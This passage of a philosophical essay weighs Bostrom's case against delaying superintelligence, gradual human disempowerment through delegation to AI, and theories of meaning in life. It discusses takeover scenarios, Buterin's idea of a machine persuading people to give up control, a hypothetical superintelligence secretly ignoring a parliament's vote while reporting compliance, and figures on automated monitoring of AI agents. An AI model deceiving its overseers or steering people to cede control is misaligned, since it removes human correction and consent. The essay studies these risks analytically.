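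Some kinds of delay could be bad for future generations, too. Bostrom warns in the 2026 paper that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, which would deny those generations whatever good a superintelligence could do for them. He also fears that governments would build a strong system of control to enforce a pause, which could take away people's say in decisions that the delay was supposed to protect.

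### The accelerationists, and doubts about the benefits

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a much blunter case against delay in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023. TechRadar quotes him as writing that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He calls it "a form of murder" to block AI that would have saved lives. Buterin's essay in response endorsed many of Andreessen's points, according to Fortune (2023), including that excessive regulation has held back progress.

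A journalist at Fortune (2023) asked whether anybody was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. Andreessen's argument is weaker if medical AI can continue during a delay. Aguirre, for example, wants to stop superintelligence but keep tools such as AlphaFold. If such tools could provide most of the medical benefits, delaying superintelligence would cause relatively few deaths. Andreessen's accusation is more serious if only a superintelligence could cure ageing, as Bostrom's model in effect assumes.

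Other critics doubt that a superintelligence would provide the promised benefits. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, argues that intelligence is not a single scale on which more is always better. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have different abilities, each suited to its circumstances. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than people in some respects and still be little help with a particular human problem.

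The chapter grants that a machine with the greatest possible intelligence in every respect might solve any solvable problem. But nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take too long to help with something as urgent as climate change. A more limited machine would help only if it were better than people at the relevant tasks, and enthusiasts rarely explain how such a machine would end poverty or stop global warming. The chapter concludes that there is too little reason to expect such benefits soon to justify substantial risks.

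Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lead to rejuvenation but does not estimate how likely this is, so it is fair to ask for specifics. The chapter's doubts about current AI systems are less likely to last, because developers may overcome those systems' limitations.

Bostrom's basic formula can also favour a risky launch when rejuvenation is unlikely. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a successful launch would give people 1,400 years, and that they would otherwise keep their 40. They would then get 176 years on average, and the break-even risk would still be 77%. With a 1% chance of rejuvenation, the break-even risk would be about 25%. To reject a risky launch because rejuvenation is doubtful, a sceptic would have to think it extremely unlikely, or refuse to give so much weight to a small chance of an enormous lifespan.

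The sceptics' doubts also weaken the argument from meaning, because a machine that could not solve humanity's major problems might not make every important decision better than people. But taking over decisions could be easier than curing ageing. A minister may rely on a machine as soon as it gives better advice than her staff, whereas nobody has ever restored an old person to the health of a 20-year-old. If machines became good enough to govern but not to rejuvenate anyone, people would lose control over important decisions without gaining the extra centuries of life that Bostrom's case against delay depends on.

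## Whether people could keep the important decisions

A minister who relies on a machine because it advises her better than her staff does still holds her office and could refuse its next plan. Premise 2 of the argument from meaning is that important decisions would pass to the machines anyway. A friendly superintelligence would not take them by force, so the premise needs another reason why the minister and her successors would stop refusing its plans. If they could go on refusing, people might benefit from the machines and keep the important decisions, and there would be little need to delay anything for the sake of meaning.

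### How advice could turn into control

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reprints a passage on how people could lose control without anyone taking it from them. Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to the passage, people will let machines make more decisions because the results are better, and will "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they have to accept whatever the machines decide. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running will become too complex for people to make intelligently, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide.

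Joy learned only when he turned the page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning. Another friend, the computer designer Danny Hillis, was calmer about the future Kurzweil described, in which people merge with robots. He said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Kaczynski saw gradual change as part of the problem, because people would never face a single moment when they could refuse to hand over power.

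People begin to hand decisions to machines when a machine's advice becomes better than their own judgement. AI research is an early example. According to a summary by gentic.news, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared the next steps that researchers and AI models chose in research sessions. In November 2025, the best model's choice was better than the researcher's 51% of the time. By April 2026, a newer model's choice was better 64% of the time.

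As a machine's advice improves, overruling it is more likely to make the outcome worse. Suppose an official rejects 80% of the machine's choices that are worse than her own, but also 20% of those that are better. If the machine's choice is better 64% of the time, about 69% of her refusals improve the outcome. If it is better 95% of the time, only about 17% do. She is as good at spotting errors as before, but the machine now makes so few that most of her refusals reject good advice. With these illustrative figures, and if every mistake does equal harm, her refusals do more harm than good once the machine is better more than 80% of the time. Following the machine may also be safer for her career, since people will blame her personally if she overrules it and is wrong.

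People might lose the skill they would need to overrule machines well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this loss to begin before machines can do the work, because firms and individuals have less reason to invest in skills they expect machines to replace. For example, an energy ministry that expects machines to forecast demand soon might stop hiring junior analysts. Twenty years later, it would have no senior analysts who could check the forecasts. Danaher worries that people's agency will waste away from disuse, but in this example the next generation would never develop the skill. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes an incentive and does not measure how much skill people have lost.

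An organisation could accept these disadvantages and keep people in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind companies that let AI systems decide about investments and supplies. One reason is that people are slow. The Decoder reports that human review of computer code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and connects this with Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If review takes a tenth of the original working time and machines make everything else instantaneous, the work can go at most ten times as fast as before, a limit that doesn't apply to a rival that skips the review.

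### Why Star Trek might not last

In Star Trek, human crews command starships whose computers are much more capable than they are. Buterin, in *My techno-optimism*, finds the arrangement appealing but "incredibly unstable". He thinks it could only be a transition stage, lasting perhaps a decade before the computers control the ships entirely. The ships would then not need the large hallways, artificial gravity and climate control that serve the crew.

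Buterin's main reason is that he expects civilisations to gain a competitive advantage by leaving control to machines. He also thinks the machines might persuade people to give up control. He asks readers to imagine that they are legally the slave of an eight-year-old child, and to consider whether they could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free if they could talk for a long time. He suspects that they could.

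A friendly machine will not manipulate people for selfish reasons, which makes the comparison less worrying. But a kind adult might still persuade the child to give up control of the household's money because the child would be better off. A friendly superintelligence could take over decisions for the same reason, unless it also cared about people having a say.

The argument from competition depends on how severe the competition is, not on the machines' motives. Buterin's claim that any degree of competition would be enough seems too strong, since companies and countries often survive for a long time with inefficient arrangements. His experience with Ethereum also gives some reason for doubt. Its developers worried that too much of the network relied on a single program, Prysm, and their efforts helped reduce its share from over 70% to below 45%. Buterin tells this story to show that a balance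 of power requires deliberate effort, but it also shows that people sometimes make that effort and partly succeed. However, the developers belonged to one community with a common goal, and rival armies would find it harder to cooperate.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues explain how competition could change whole societies. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and economies need workers. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI systems did the work and ran the police, and most tax revenue came from their owners' profits, a government would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue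 and can give the public less attention.

In the milder scenario, called relative disempowerment, people may be rich and the state may work very well, with less crime and better public services. Politicians still formally make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. This is very close to the comfortable world that the argument from meaning describes. In the harsher scenario, people struggle to meet their basic needs, which would not happen under a friendly superintelligence.

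Kulveit and colleagues also warn that attempts to solve the problem may shift it elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens no longer have to worry about wages, but they now depend on a government that doesn't need their work. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls this sort of danger the "Phase 2" problem, because it would remain after people had made AI systems safe and prevented their catastrophic misuse.

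*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes in reply, disputes that everyone would lose power. Its author points out that people own the capital, so they would receive its income even if nobody earned a wage. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would also have strong reasons to stay in control. Truthful AI systems would warn them about any coming loss of power, and the leaders would be few enough to agree on how to prevent it. The author therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small group, and guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

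This is a strong objection to the claim that *all* people would be disempowered, but it does not show that most people would keep a say. Kaczynski had already considered the possibility that a tiny elite would control the large machines while the average person controlled only a car and a personal computer. A citizen who could no longer influence energy policy would have lost the same thing whether a machine or twelve executives set it. Owning capital would not necessarily change this, because a person can receive income from a company without any say in what it does.

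The notes also accept much of premise 2. They predict that people will do almost none of the work or decision-making, and say this would be good if the AI systems were well aligned. They compare human control to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and warn that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. So they mainly disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether the machines' decisions would be good for people. A defender of the argument from meaning could agree with the notes about that and still regret that people had stopped deciding.

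Critics also ask why people would let this happen. In a comment on the forum version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader asks what would stop politicians from winning elections by campaigning against a system that built monuments to AI while everyone starved. Hungry voters would probably support such a campaign, but it would be harder to persuade comfortable people to accept worse public services in return for more control.

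In *Why do we need social singularity*, Petr Jedlička (2026) makes the more general criticism that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes disempowerment worse and leave out feedback that could slow it down, such as organised resistance and conflict. He also argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its actual effects. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw their money, which can cause the bank to fail. In the same way, people who expect to lose control to machines might resist long before they lose it. Jedlička calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", which could occur even if a technological singularity never did.

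The 50,000 signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence suggest that some resistance has begun. But Jedlička's list of social mechanisms also includes attachment, and people who are attached to an AI adviser may defend it against politicians who want to restrict it. His criticism gives good reason to doubt that the drift is inevitable, but less reason to think that the people who resist would win, particularly if the other side had better advice.

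### How far delegation has gone

AI companies are a good place to look for early signs of delegation because they probably have the best access to AI systems and face strong competition. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its AI system, Claude, performs. Its scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task (AL4) means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at or above AL3, the level at which Claude does large parts of a task under close direction.

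Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that a system at AL5 would identify a problem itself, decide what work was needed, and then develop, test and deploy a solution. So at AL4, a person still chooses the problem. In a post the same month on automating its own research, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities. At both companies, machines do a growing share of the work while people decide what it is for. This matches the earlier example of a power grid that machines build and run while a parliament sets its targets.

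However, AI can take over decisions as well as tasks. A research project involves many small decisions about what to try next, and the newer model beat the human researcher at these 64% of the time. According to gentic.news, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach has reached a dead end. If they lost that advantage too, a company that still had people set its research priorities would end up with worse ones.

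Supervision may also involve less human judgement than the word suggests. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks their actions before they take effect, and a second system reviews their activity afterwards. Mint reports that the second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. This system is meant to catch dangerous behaviour, so the figures do not include researchers' own checks on the quality of Claude's work.

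Both companies are reporting on themselves. Anthropic built its index from internal records, such as messages between employees, and outsiders have reason to be careful with such figures. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey of how employees used its model provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, among other things, and noted that people often answer such questions inaccurately. That criticism does not apply directly to the September index, which used a different method. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, which would make its figures easier to check.

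Outside the laboratories, people often use AI without handing over the whole task. In an edition of its Economic Index published after the September 2025 one, Anthropic found that just over half of conversations on Claude's website involved learning, getting feedback or working with Claude to improve something. Customers who connected their own software to Claude still mostly automated tasks. Most of the tasks in both groups were nothing like energy policy, so the figures are weak evidence about consequential decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, as well as the systems' role in forming policy, which would test premise 2 much more directly.

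### Enhancing human minds

If people lose important decisions to machines because the machines think faster and know more, they could try to improve their own minds. Buterin considers this the most natural way for people to keep their agency in a world with superintelligence. In *My techno-optimism*, he proposes starting with image-editing software in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a draft. Brain–computer interfaces would come next, and could cut the time it takes to exchange information with a machine from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually, people might improve their brains biologically or upload their minds to run on computers.

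Buterin argues that people who took part in every step of a decision would have less reason to leave overall planning to a machine. Danaher's "cyborg utopia" has a similar aim, although Danaher doubts that the technology will arrive in time. Buterin acknowledges that some of these enhancements are irreversible, that they may benefit powerful people more than everyone else, and that a brain–computer interface can read from and write to a person's mind. He wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work so that companies do not control it. Even so, if only a few people could afford the enhancements, most people would lose their say to enhanced humans instead of machines.

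Enhancement would also have to go very far to survive competition, changing how people think as well as how quickly they communicate with machines. Suppose a person takes ten seconds to consider a plan and one second to tell the machine her answer. An interface could send her answer almost instantly, but she would still need ten seconds to think. Buterin expects a superintelligence to think a thousand times faster than people do, so in those ten seconds it could do as much thinking as she does in almost three hours.

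Uploaded people might be able to think at the speed of machines. But Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson in which uploads form an economy too fast for anyone else to compete in. Competition in that economy favours short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Such copies might keep making the important decisions, but many of the people Buterin hopes to protect would not recognise the result as a human life. Those people could forbid such extreme changes, but then they would need some other protection against rivals who allowed them.

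### Machines that leave problems to people

A friendly superintelligence could deliberately leave people problems to solve, an idea Yudkowsky discusses in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He starts from the legal practice of following precedent, which helps people plan because they can predict what the courts will do, even if a judge could sometimes find a better ruling. A superintelligence might similarly follow a few predictable rules instead of improving every detail of people's lives. For example, it could stop pandemics and asteroids but let a parliament choose its own energy policy and live with the consequences.

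The superintelligence would sometimes have to withhold its advice, because ministers who could ask for the best plan would probably go back to signing whatever it suggested. But the more a decision matters, the more harm the superintelligence has to tolerate if it lets people get it wrong. During the campaigner's ten years of work against leaded petrol, for example, children would go on breathing lead, although the superintelligence could have ended the problem on the first day. It could promise to intervene only when the harm was severe or irreversible, but that would leave people with less important decisions.

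Somebody also has to choose which problems the machine leaves alone. If the machine chooses, it keeps one of the most consequential decisions. If people write the rules before building the machine, they make that decision themselves, but their grandchildren would have the same power only if they had a way to change the rules. Whether a role is worth having if it exists only because a machine has stepped aside depends on what makes a project meaningful.

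Competition would not threaten this arrangement if there were only one superintelligence and nobody could build another. If there were several, people could switch to one that was more willing to help. The parents of a sick child would have a strong reason to switch, and a government facing a more powerful rival might too. The arrangement could then survive only if all the superintelligences kept to similar limits, or if the law banned using those that did not.

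### Decisions reserved by law

Governments could reserve certain decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI autonomy in particular fields, and restricting AI systems' right to own assets or take part in markets. Aguirre goes further and proposes preventing the most capable machines from being built. Many countries already reserve some decisions for people who are not the greatest experts. For example, a jury decides whether a defendant is guilty, although the judge knows more about the law.

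For many important decisions, waiting for people to decide would do little harm. Power stations take years to build, so a parliament could spend another month debating energy policy, whereas a minute's delay in shooting down a missile could be disastrous. The greater risk in energy policy is that people would choose a worse plan than a machine would. Machines could reduce this risk by predicting the effects of several plans and leaving parliament to choose among them. The choice between cheaper heating and cleaner air depends partly on what people want. A machine might correctly predict how citizens would vote, but if it acted on that prediction, they would not have made the decision themselves.

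Reserving the use of force for people could even make a society safer. *My techno-optimism* credits people in the chain of command with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the opening of the Berlin Wall. Soldiers can refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with obedient robots would remove that check. A friendly superintelligence would presumably refuse too, but people would then depend on its conscience instead of their own.

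Competition would put pressure on these laws. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies will have a stronger incentive to evade the laws if complying means sacrificing more value, and that countries which refuse to delegate may end up weaker than countries that do. How much weaker would depend on how much growth they gave up. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and the one that reserves decisions for people grows by 2% a year while its rival grows by 3%. After 20 years, the rival's economy would be about 22% larger, which the slower country could probably tolerate. If the rival grew by 10% a year and the slower country by 3%, the rival's economy would be about 3.7 times as large. Voters might then give up their reserved decisions to catch up, or the rival might be able to force them to.

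Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such laws to serve mostly as temporary measures unless countries coordinate. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful about coordination because governments can regulate companies and only a few countries lead in AI. Those countries deal with one another repeatedly, so each has a reason to keep its agreements if it wants the others to keep theirs. Truthful AI systems could also help them negotiate. But the paper makes these points about preventing harm to people. Its author would not want to ban replacing human decision-makers once there was strong evidence that AI was aligned, and countries able to coordinate on such a ban might not want one either.

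A law can also require a person's approval without ensuring that she uses her own judgement. British monarchs still have to approve every new law, but none has refused since 1708. A minister whose approval was legally required could also end up approving everything if she could not understand the plans or if every refusal caused an outcry. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to produce work that people can understand, and developing AI delegates that faithfully represent individual citizens. A delegate could explain a policy to a citizen and argue for what she wanted, which would give her more influence than she has now. But if it also worked out what she ought to want and voted for her, she would no longer be making the decision herself.

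To keep real control over the decisions reserved for them, legislators would need to practice judging plans and sometimes reject them. A parliament might decide some questions every year without help from machines, and pay for experts who could check the machines' advice on the rest. The public would have to accept somewhat worse decisions, and the gap in quality would grow as the machines improved.

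## Whether meaning depends on making a difference

According to Premise 4 of the argument from meaning, meaning in life depends in part on having projects that matter. If that is true, citizens have a reason to let their parliament keep the power to reject a machine's plans, even though it will sometimes choose worse ones. Most defenders of the argument think a project matters when somebody needs the result. But a person can care about a result, work hard for it or even cause it without being needed, and philosophers disagree about which of these gives a life meaning.

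### The experience machine and the results machine

In Robert Nozick's experience machine, a person could seem to write the most celebrated novel in history or win a war without ever knowing that none of it had happened. In *The Good Cause Account of the Meaning of Life*, Aaron Smuts (2013) reports that everyone he has asked, apart from a couple of undergraduates, would refuse to enter it. Most of those who refused wanted to write the novel, not just think they had written it.

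Smuts thinks this refutes the view that feeling fulfilled is enough for a meaningful life, but not the view that only experiences affect a person's well-being, since people want many things besides their own well-being. Someone who devotes herself to curing cancer inside the machine might feel more fulfilled than a real researcher, but the machine contains no cancer patients. A subjectivist could reply that meaning depends on whether a person actually gets what she cares about, and the woman in the machine does not, because she cares about patients and has cured none.

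A superintelligence could create the same problem without plugging anyone in. It could let a parliament debate and vote, but then carry out a different plan and report that it had followed the vote. The legislators would wrongly believe that they were governing the country.

Nozick also imagined a results machine, which produces in the real world any result a person would have produced. The patients are now real and recover, but she only pressed a button. Smuts doubts that she would be responsible for the cure in the relevant sense, just as oxygen is necessary for a house fire but isn't the cause investigators are looking for. Pressing a button is also too easy to be much of an achievement, although he thinks it would add meaning to her life if reaching the button took great effort and danger. A minister who signs whatever plan a machine gives her has something close to a results machine.

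So the results have to be real, and a person has to produce them herself. Neither thought experiment shows that she must be the only one who could have produced them.

### Causing good without being needed

Smuts's theory is that a life is meaningful to the extent that it is causally responsible for good. His main example is George Bailey, the small-town banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks he is a failure until an angel shows him how much worse the town would have been without him. Smuts argues that George's life was already meaningful before he found out, so a person need not feel fulfilled, or even notice the good she does. He accepts, and Wolf denies, that Sisyphus's life would have some meaning if the rolling stone scared off vultures. He also accepts that a dog like Lassie could have a meaningful life, so on his account being a pet is compatible with meaning if the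 pet does some good.

The angel's method suggests a different theory, in which a life's meaning depends on how the world differs from one where the person never lived. The philosopher Erik Wielenberg calls this difference "external meaning". Smuts rejects the theory. Suppose the angel had shown George a happier town, where his mother had a different son who became rich and generous, and his wife married a more cheerful man. George would be miserable to see it, but Smuts thinks he would still have done all the good he did.

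In his other example, Smuts supposes that without Hitler, another Nazi would have committed the same crimes just as effectively, and that Hitler once gave a hungry child a hot meal. The meal would then be the only difference Hitler made, so the counterfactual theory implies that his life had positive meaning. Smuts finds this absurd. An assassin has killed someone even if a second gunman was ready to fire, and Smuts thinks people likewise get credit for the good they cause even if someone else would have done it.

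This is a strong objection to measuring meaning only by counterfactual contribution. If Smuts is right, a nurse keeps this source of meaning as long as she does the work herself, even if a machine could have done it. The argument from meaning therefore has to show that machines would actually replace people in such work.

### Importance and rank

In *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, Guy Kahane discusses importance, which people often confuse with meaning. He holds that a thing's importance within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the overall value there, compared with other things in the domain. The playwright Ben Jonson would have been much more important if Shakespeare had died very young, even if Jonson's plays and influence had stayed the same. Similarly, a superintelligence could make people less important without making anything they do worse.

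Kahane argues that causal power is neither sufficient nor necessary for importance. He imagines a device that can change the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. Using it would have an enormous effect on the universe but make nothing better or worse, so he thinks the device would be as pointless as Sisyphus's stone. To show that importance doesn't require influence, he notes that Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his manuscripts. If Brod had obeyed, Kahane thinks, Kafka would still have been an extraordinarily important writer, though nobody would have known it. Kahane also thinks that if there is no life beyond Earth, people and animals are immensely important to the universe even if they never leave the planet, because everything of value is on Earth.

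This makes it harder to defend premise 4 by appealing to importance. If the machines felt nothing, almost everything of value would still be in the lives of people and animals, so even pampered and powerless people would matter a great deal. According to Kahane, whatever is important deserves attention and concern, and a friendly superintelligence would give these people plenty of both. Buterin objects that they would have no influence, but on Kahane's account, lacking influence does not in itself make them less important.

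Kahane also thinks that importance and meaning are distinct. Many meaningful lives are not important in any interesting sense, and the leader of an intergalactic civilisation could still wonder whether her life was meaningful. So people could become less important relative to machines and still keep most of the meaning in their lives.

### Effort, skill and the achievement gap

Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement gives the least weight to being needed. In *The Value of Achievements*, Bradford (2012) argues that even when an achievement produces something as valuable as a cure for cancer, the product explains only part of the achievement's value, and the rest comes from its difficulty. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a blog post summarising her book on the subject, Bradford (2016) describes an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in some product. The product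 itself can be worthless. Being at the top of Mount Everest is worthless, for example, but climbing there is an achievement, unlike taking a helicopter. Tying one's shoelaces is not normally an achievement, but it is for a man with one arm.

Although people usually try to avoid difficulty, Bradford argues that it can be good because difficult tasks exercise the will more than easy ones. She considers the will a characteristically human capacity, and holds that using such capacities well is good in itself. She supports this with hobbies such as baking bread. People bake their own bread when they could easily get better bread, which suggests that they find the difficult activity worthwhile for its own sake. A machine that bakes perfect bread would make no difference to these bakers, because they can already buy better bread than they make.

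*Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that Bradford focuses too much on the will, and counts an activity as an achievement if it fully exercises any of a range of human capacities. People could keep exercising those capacities under machine rule, too. Both accounts therefore avoid defining human achievement as whatever AI cannot do yet, which would force people to keep shortening the list. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) compares that approach to a "god of the gaps" philosophy.

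Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm draw on Bradford's work but are less reassuring. They assess an achievement by the value of its output, how much the person contributed to producing that output, how much effort or time she committed, and whether she acted voluntarily. Automation can reduce the first three at once, even for people who keep their jobs. A car designer who switches to maintaining the machines that design cars contributes less directly to the cars, and one who just follows a machine's instructions no longer does the hard thinking. Danaher and Nyholm call the result an achievement gap.

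Nyholm illustrates this with the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. AlphaGo could not move the stones itself, so an employee of its developer sat at the board and placed them. As Tubali recounts in *The hidden cost of letting AI make your life easier*, nobody gave this man any of the credit. Somebody had to do his job, but he achieved almost nothing by doing it. His case shows that being needed is not enough for meaning, and Nyholm expects more people to end up in jobs like his.

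Nyholm thinks AI would make life more meaningful if it took over the meaningless tasks and left people the meaningful ones. The evidence is not encouraging, though. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares jobs' exposure to automation with how satisfying and meaningful workers find them. The jobs easiest to automate were the less meaningful ones in data from 2013, but not in data from 2023. Occupations now exposed include teaching and therapy.

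Bradford and the theorists of the achievement gap disagree most over difficulty that people could avoid. Danaher and Nyholm say that nobody earns more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, whereas Bradford's baker does something worthwhile by baking instead of going to the bakery. The two claims are compatible if it matters who bears the burden of the difficulty. A climber who refuses a helicopter tires only herself, but a doctor who refuses to use a better treatment because she would rather invent her own harms her patients.

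### A cure that could come sooner

Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a day. A researcher would find the cure in about ten years, and a machine would find it in one day. If the machine acts, her work is redundant. If it holds back so that she can succeed, about 3.65 million more people die before the cure arrives.

Few people would think her career was worth those deaths, and the theories of meaning do not imply that it was. Bradford says that obligations to other people often give stronger reasons than the value of achievement does. On Smuts's account, the researcher would be responsible for the cure. But if she had asked the machine to wait, she would also share responsibility for the deaths, and harm counts against meaning. If somebody else had told the machine to wait without telling her, her position would resemble that of the legislators whose votes changed nothing. The patients and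 her cure would be real, but she would be mistaken about why the patients needed her.

Her contribution also depends on what the machine would do if she failed. If it would step in on day 3,651, her ten years of work would have prevented only one day's deaths, which is 1,000 lives. For her role to be fully consequential, the machine would have to promise never to step in, but then her failure could leave the patients without a cure forever.

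If the disease were less deadly, fewer people would die during the delay, but the cure would also matter less. If the disease killed 10 people a day, waiting for her would lead to 36,490 deaths instead of 3,649,000, and her cure would save a hundredth as many people each day. The daily death toll that makes her work important also makes it wrong to wait for her. Only a shorter delay would reduce the deaths from waiting without making her work less important, and the delay would be short only if she were almost as good as the machine.

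The dilemma therefore affects any self-limiting machine that leaves people serious problems to solve, but not projects for which nobody has to wait. A mathematician could, like Suits's Seeker, refuse to look at a machine's proof of a theorem with no practical use, but nobody would need her own proof. The daughter who learns a piano piece for her father is needed, and nobody dies while she practises, but her role is small.

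Some large decisions might avoid the dilemma too. Suppose a country has to choose between much longer holidays and much more beautiful cities, and both would be equally good for its people. A machine could not choose better than they could, so leaving the decision to them would not make the outcome worse. But choosing one over the other would not change the amount of value in the country. If importance depends only on that amount, as Kahane holds, and if we compare the two outcomes with each other, the vote would make no more difference than moving a lifeless planet.

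That seems wrong, because the voters and their children will live very different lives depending on the result. A person can care about having shaped her country without believing that it would otherwise have been worse. Decisions like this are the best candidates for consequential roles that people could keep without sacrificing anyone. They may be rare, since a machine with detailed knowledge of people would often identify one option as slightly better for them. But voters could reasonably accept that small loss, though not 3,649,000 deaths.

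### Ordinary lives

Most people in history made no decisions of wide consequence, such as setting their country's laws or deciding whether it went to war, yet many of them lived meaningful lives. If meaning required such decisions, only a few people, such as kings and generals, would have had meaningful lives, which is hard to believe. Bradford counts subsistence farmers and stay-at-home parents among people who lead lives of achievement.

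This objection defeats the claim that a meaningful life requires a personal part in consequential decisions, but it is weaker against the claim that somebody has to need what a person does. The farmer's children would have gone hungry if she had stopped working, and her neighbours relied on her at harvest. George Bailey never left his home town, but its people needed his loans. A superintelligence that provided everything would remove these small local needs along with the large ones, so the farmer's life is a poor model of life under machine rule.

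Her children also loved her and would not have wanted a machine to replace her, however well it cooked. This need for a particular person could survive a singularity. We cannot tell from history how much of the meaning in her life came from the love and how much from providing the food, because nearly every family that people have studied had both together.

### Replaceable people

Many people already do jobs that somebody else would have done just as well. *Contribution, Replaceability and the Meaning of Our Lives* (2021) argues that this threatens the common-sense idea of making a contribution, and that it applies to influential people as well as ordinary workers. It also suggests that making a contribution nobody else would have made may be very important for meaning. If replaceable people still live meaningful lives, machines that could replace everyone might seem to change little.

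One reply is that a nurse who could be replaced still does the work, so on Smuts's account the good it does is hers, whereas under machine rule she would not have the job.

The nurse is also harder to replace than she seems. If she had chosen another career, her hospital would have hired a nurse who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, and that nurse's employer would have had to find someone too. Unless the last vacancy in the chain went to someone who would not otherwise have gone into nursing, some ward would be a nurse short. If hospitals could run as many copies of a machine as they needed, no ward would be short, so her choice of career would not affect how many patients get care.

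Counterfactual contribution is a crude measure when several people can produce the same result. If two lifeguards pull a child out of the sea together and either could have done it alone, neither made a difference by this measure, although the child is alive because of them. In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere (2019) recommends a method from game theory that divides the credit among everyone involved. The shares add up to the whole result, and people who contribute equally get equal shares, so each lifeguard gets half. If 998 machines joined the rescue and each could also have managed it alone, each lifeguard's share would fall to a thousandth. Unlike Smuts's account, this method captures how a person's contribution can become trivial even while she goes on taking part.

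### Shared authorship

In a country with 30 million voters, one person's vote almost never changes the result of an election. If a machine took over the government, the voters together would go from deciding everything to deciding nothing. Yet each voter might seem to lose very little, because her counterfactual contribution would fall only from almost nothing to nothing. Adding up these 30 million small losses would miss the collective loss. Sempere's method counts it, because the voters' equal shares add up to the whole decision before the takeover and to zero afterwards.

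People may therefore lose an authorship of their history that they only ever held collectively. Kahane partly supports this idea, though he does not discuss machine rule. He writes that hardly anyone is important on a world scale, but it can still matter to people that humanity is important and that they contribute to it in small ways. He adds that a philosopher's footnote to a footnote to Plato means more if thousands of other civilisations have not already had the same thoughts. A superintelligence that had already thought of everything would make the footnote mean less in the same way, even if the philosopher never expected anyone to remember her name.

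This is the best reply to the objection from ordinary lives, but it has a weakness. The medieval farmer could not vote and took no part in most of the decisions that shaped her country. She shared in authorship only because the people who made those decisions were human. If that was enough for her, it might be enough for her descendants that humans built the machines. If it was not, most people never had any shared authorship to lose, and only those who can take part in government would lose much. Gervet's question about whether people are history's authors or its audience would also have had a discouraging answer for most of the past.

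Shared authorship is probably still worth protecting. Citizens who have helped govern themselves may reasonably refuse to return to the farmer's position, even if her life was meaningful. But shared authorship is one source of meaning among several, and a fairly recent one for most families.

### How far each theory supports the argument

Theories based on counterfactual contribution support the argument most strongly, because they imply that a person's work would lose its meaning once a machine was ready to do it. They also imply that many nurses' and teachers' work has little meaning now. Someone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to reject the theories, and therefore the support they give the argument.

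Smuts's theory supports premise 4 more selectively. People would have less meaningful lives if machines did most of the good, but they would keep whatever meaning came from being kind to one another. But the theory is a poor basis for delay. If meaning consists in causing good, the people who build a friendly superintelligence might have some of the most meaningful lives in history, provided the good it later causes is not too remote to count as theirs, while people who delay a cure could make their own lives less meaningful.

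If feeling fulfilled is enough, premise 4 is false, but then a life in the experience machine could also be meaningful. Bradford's theory gives a more attractive reason to reject the premise, since people could still do difficult things skilfully when nobody needed the results. It leaves room for a weaker version of the premise, because she agrees that a valuable product makes an achievement more valuable. A woman who spends ten years trying to climb a mountain may work as hard as one who spends ten years developing a cure, but the cure makes the second woman's achievement more valuable. Danaher and Nyholm's account also supports this weaker version, and so does Wolf's, provided that people could still find worthwhile things to engage with actively.

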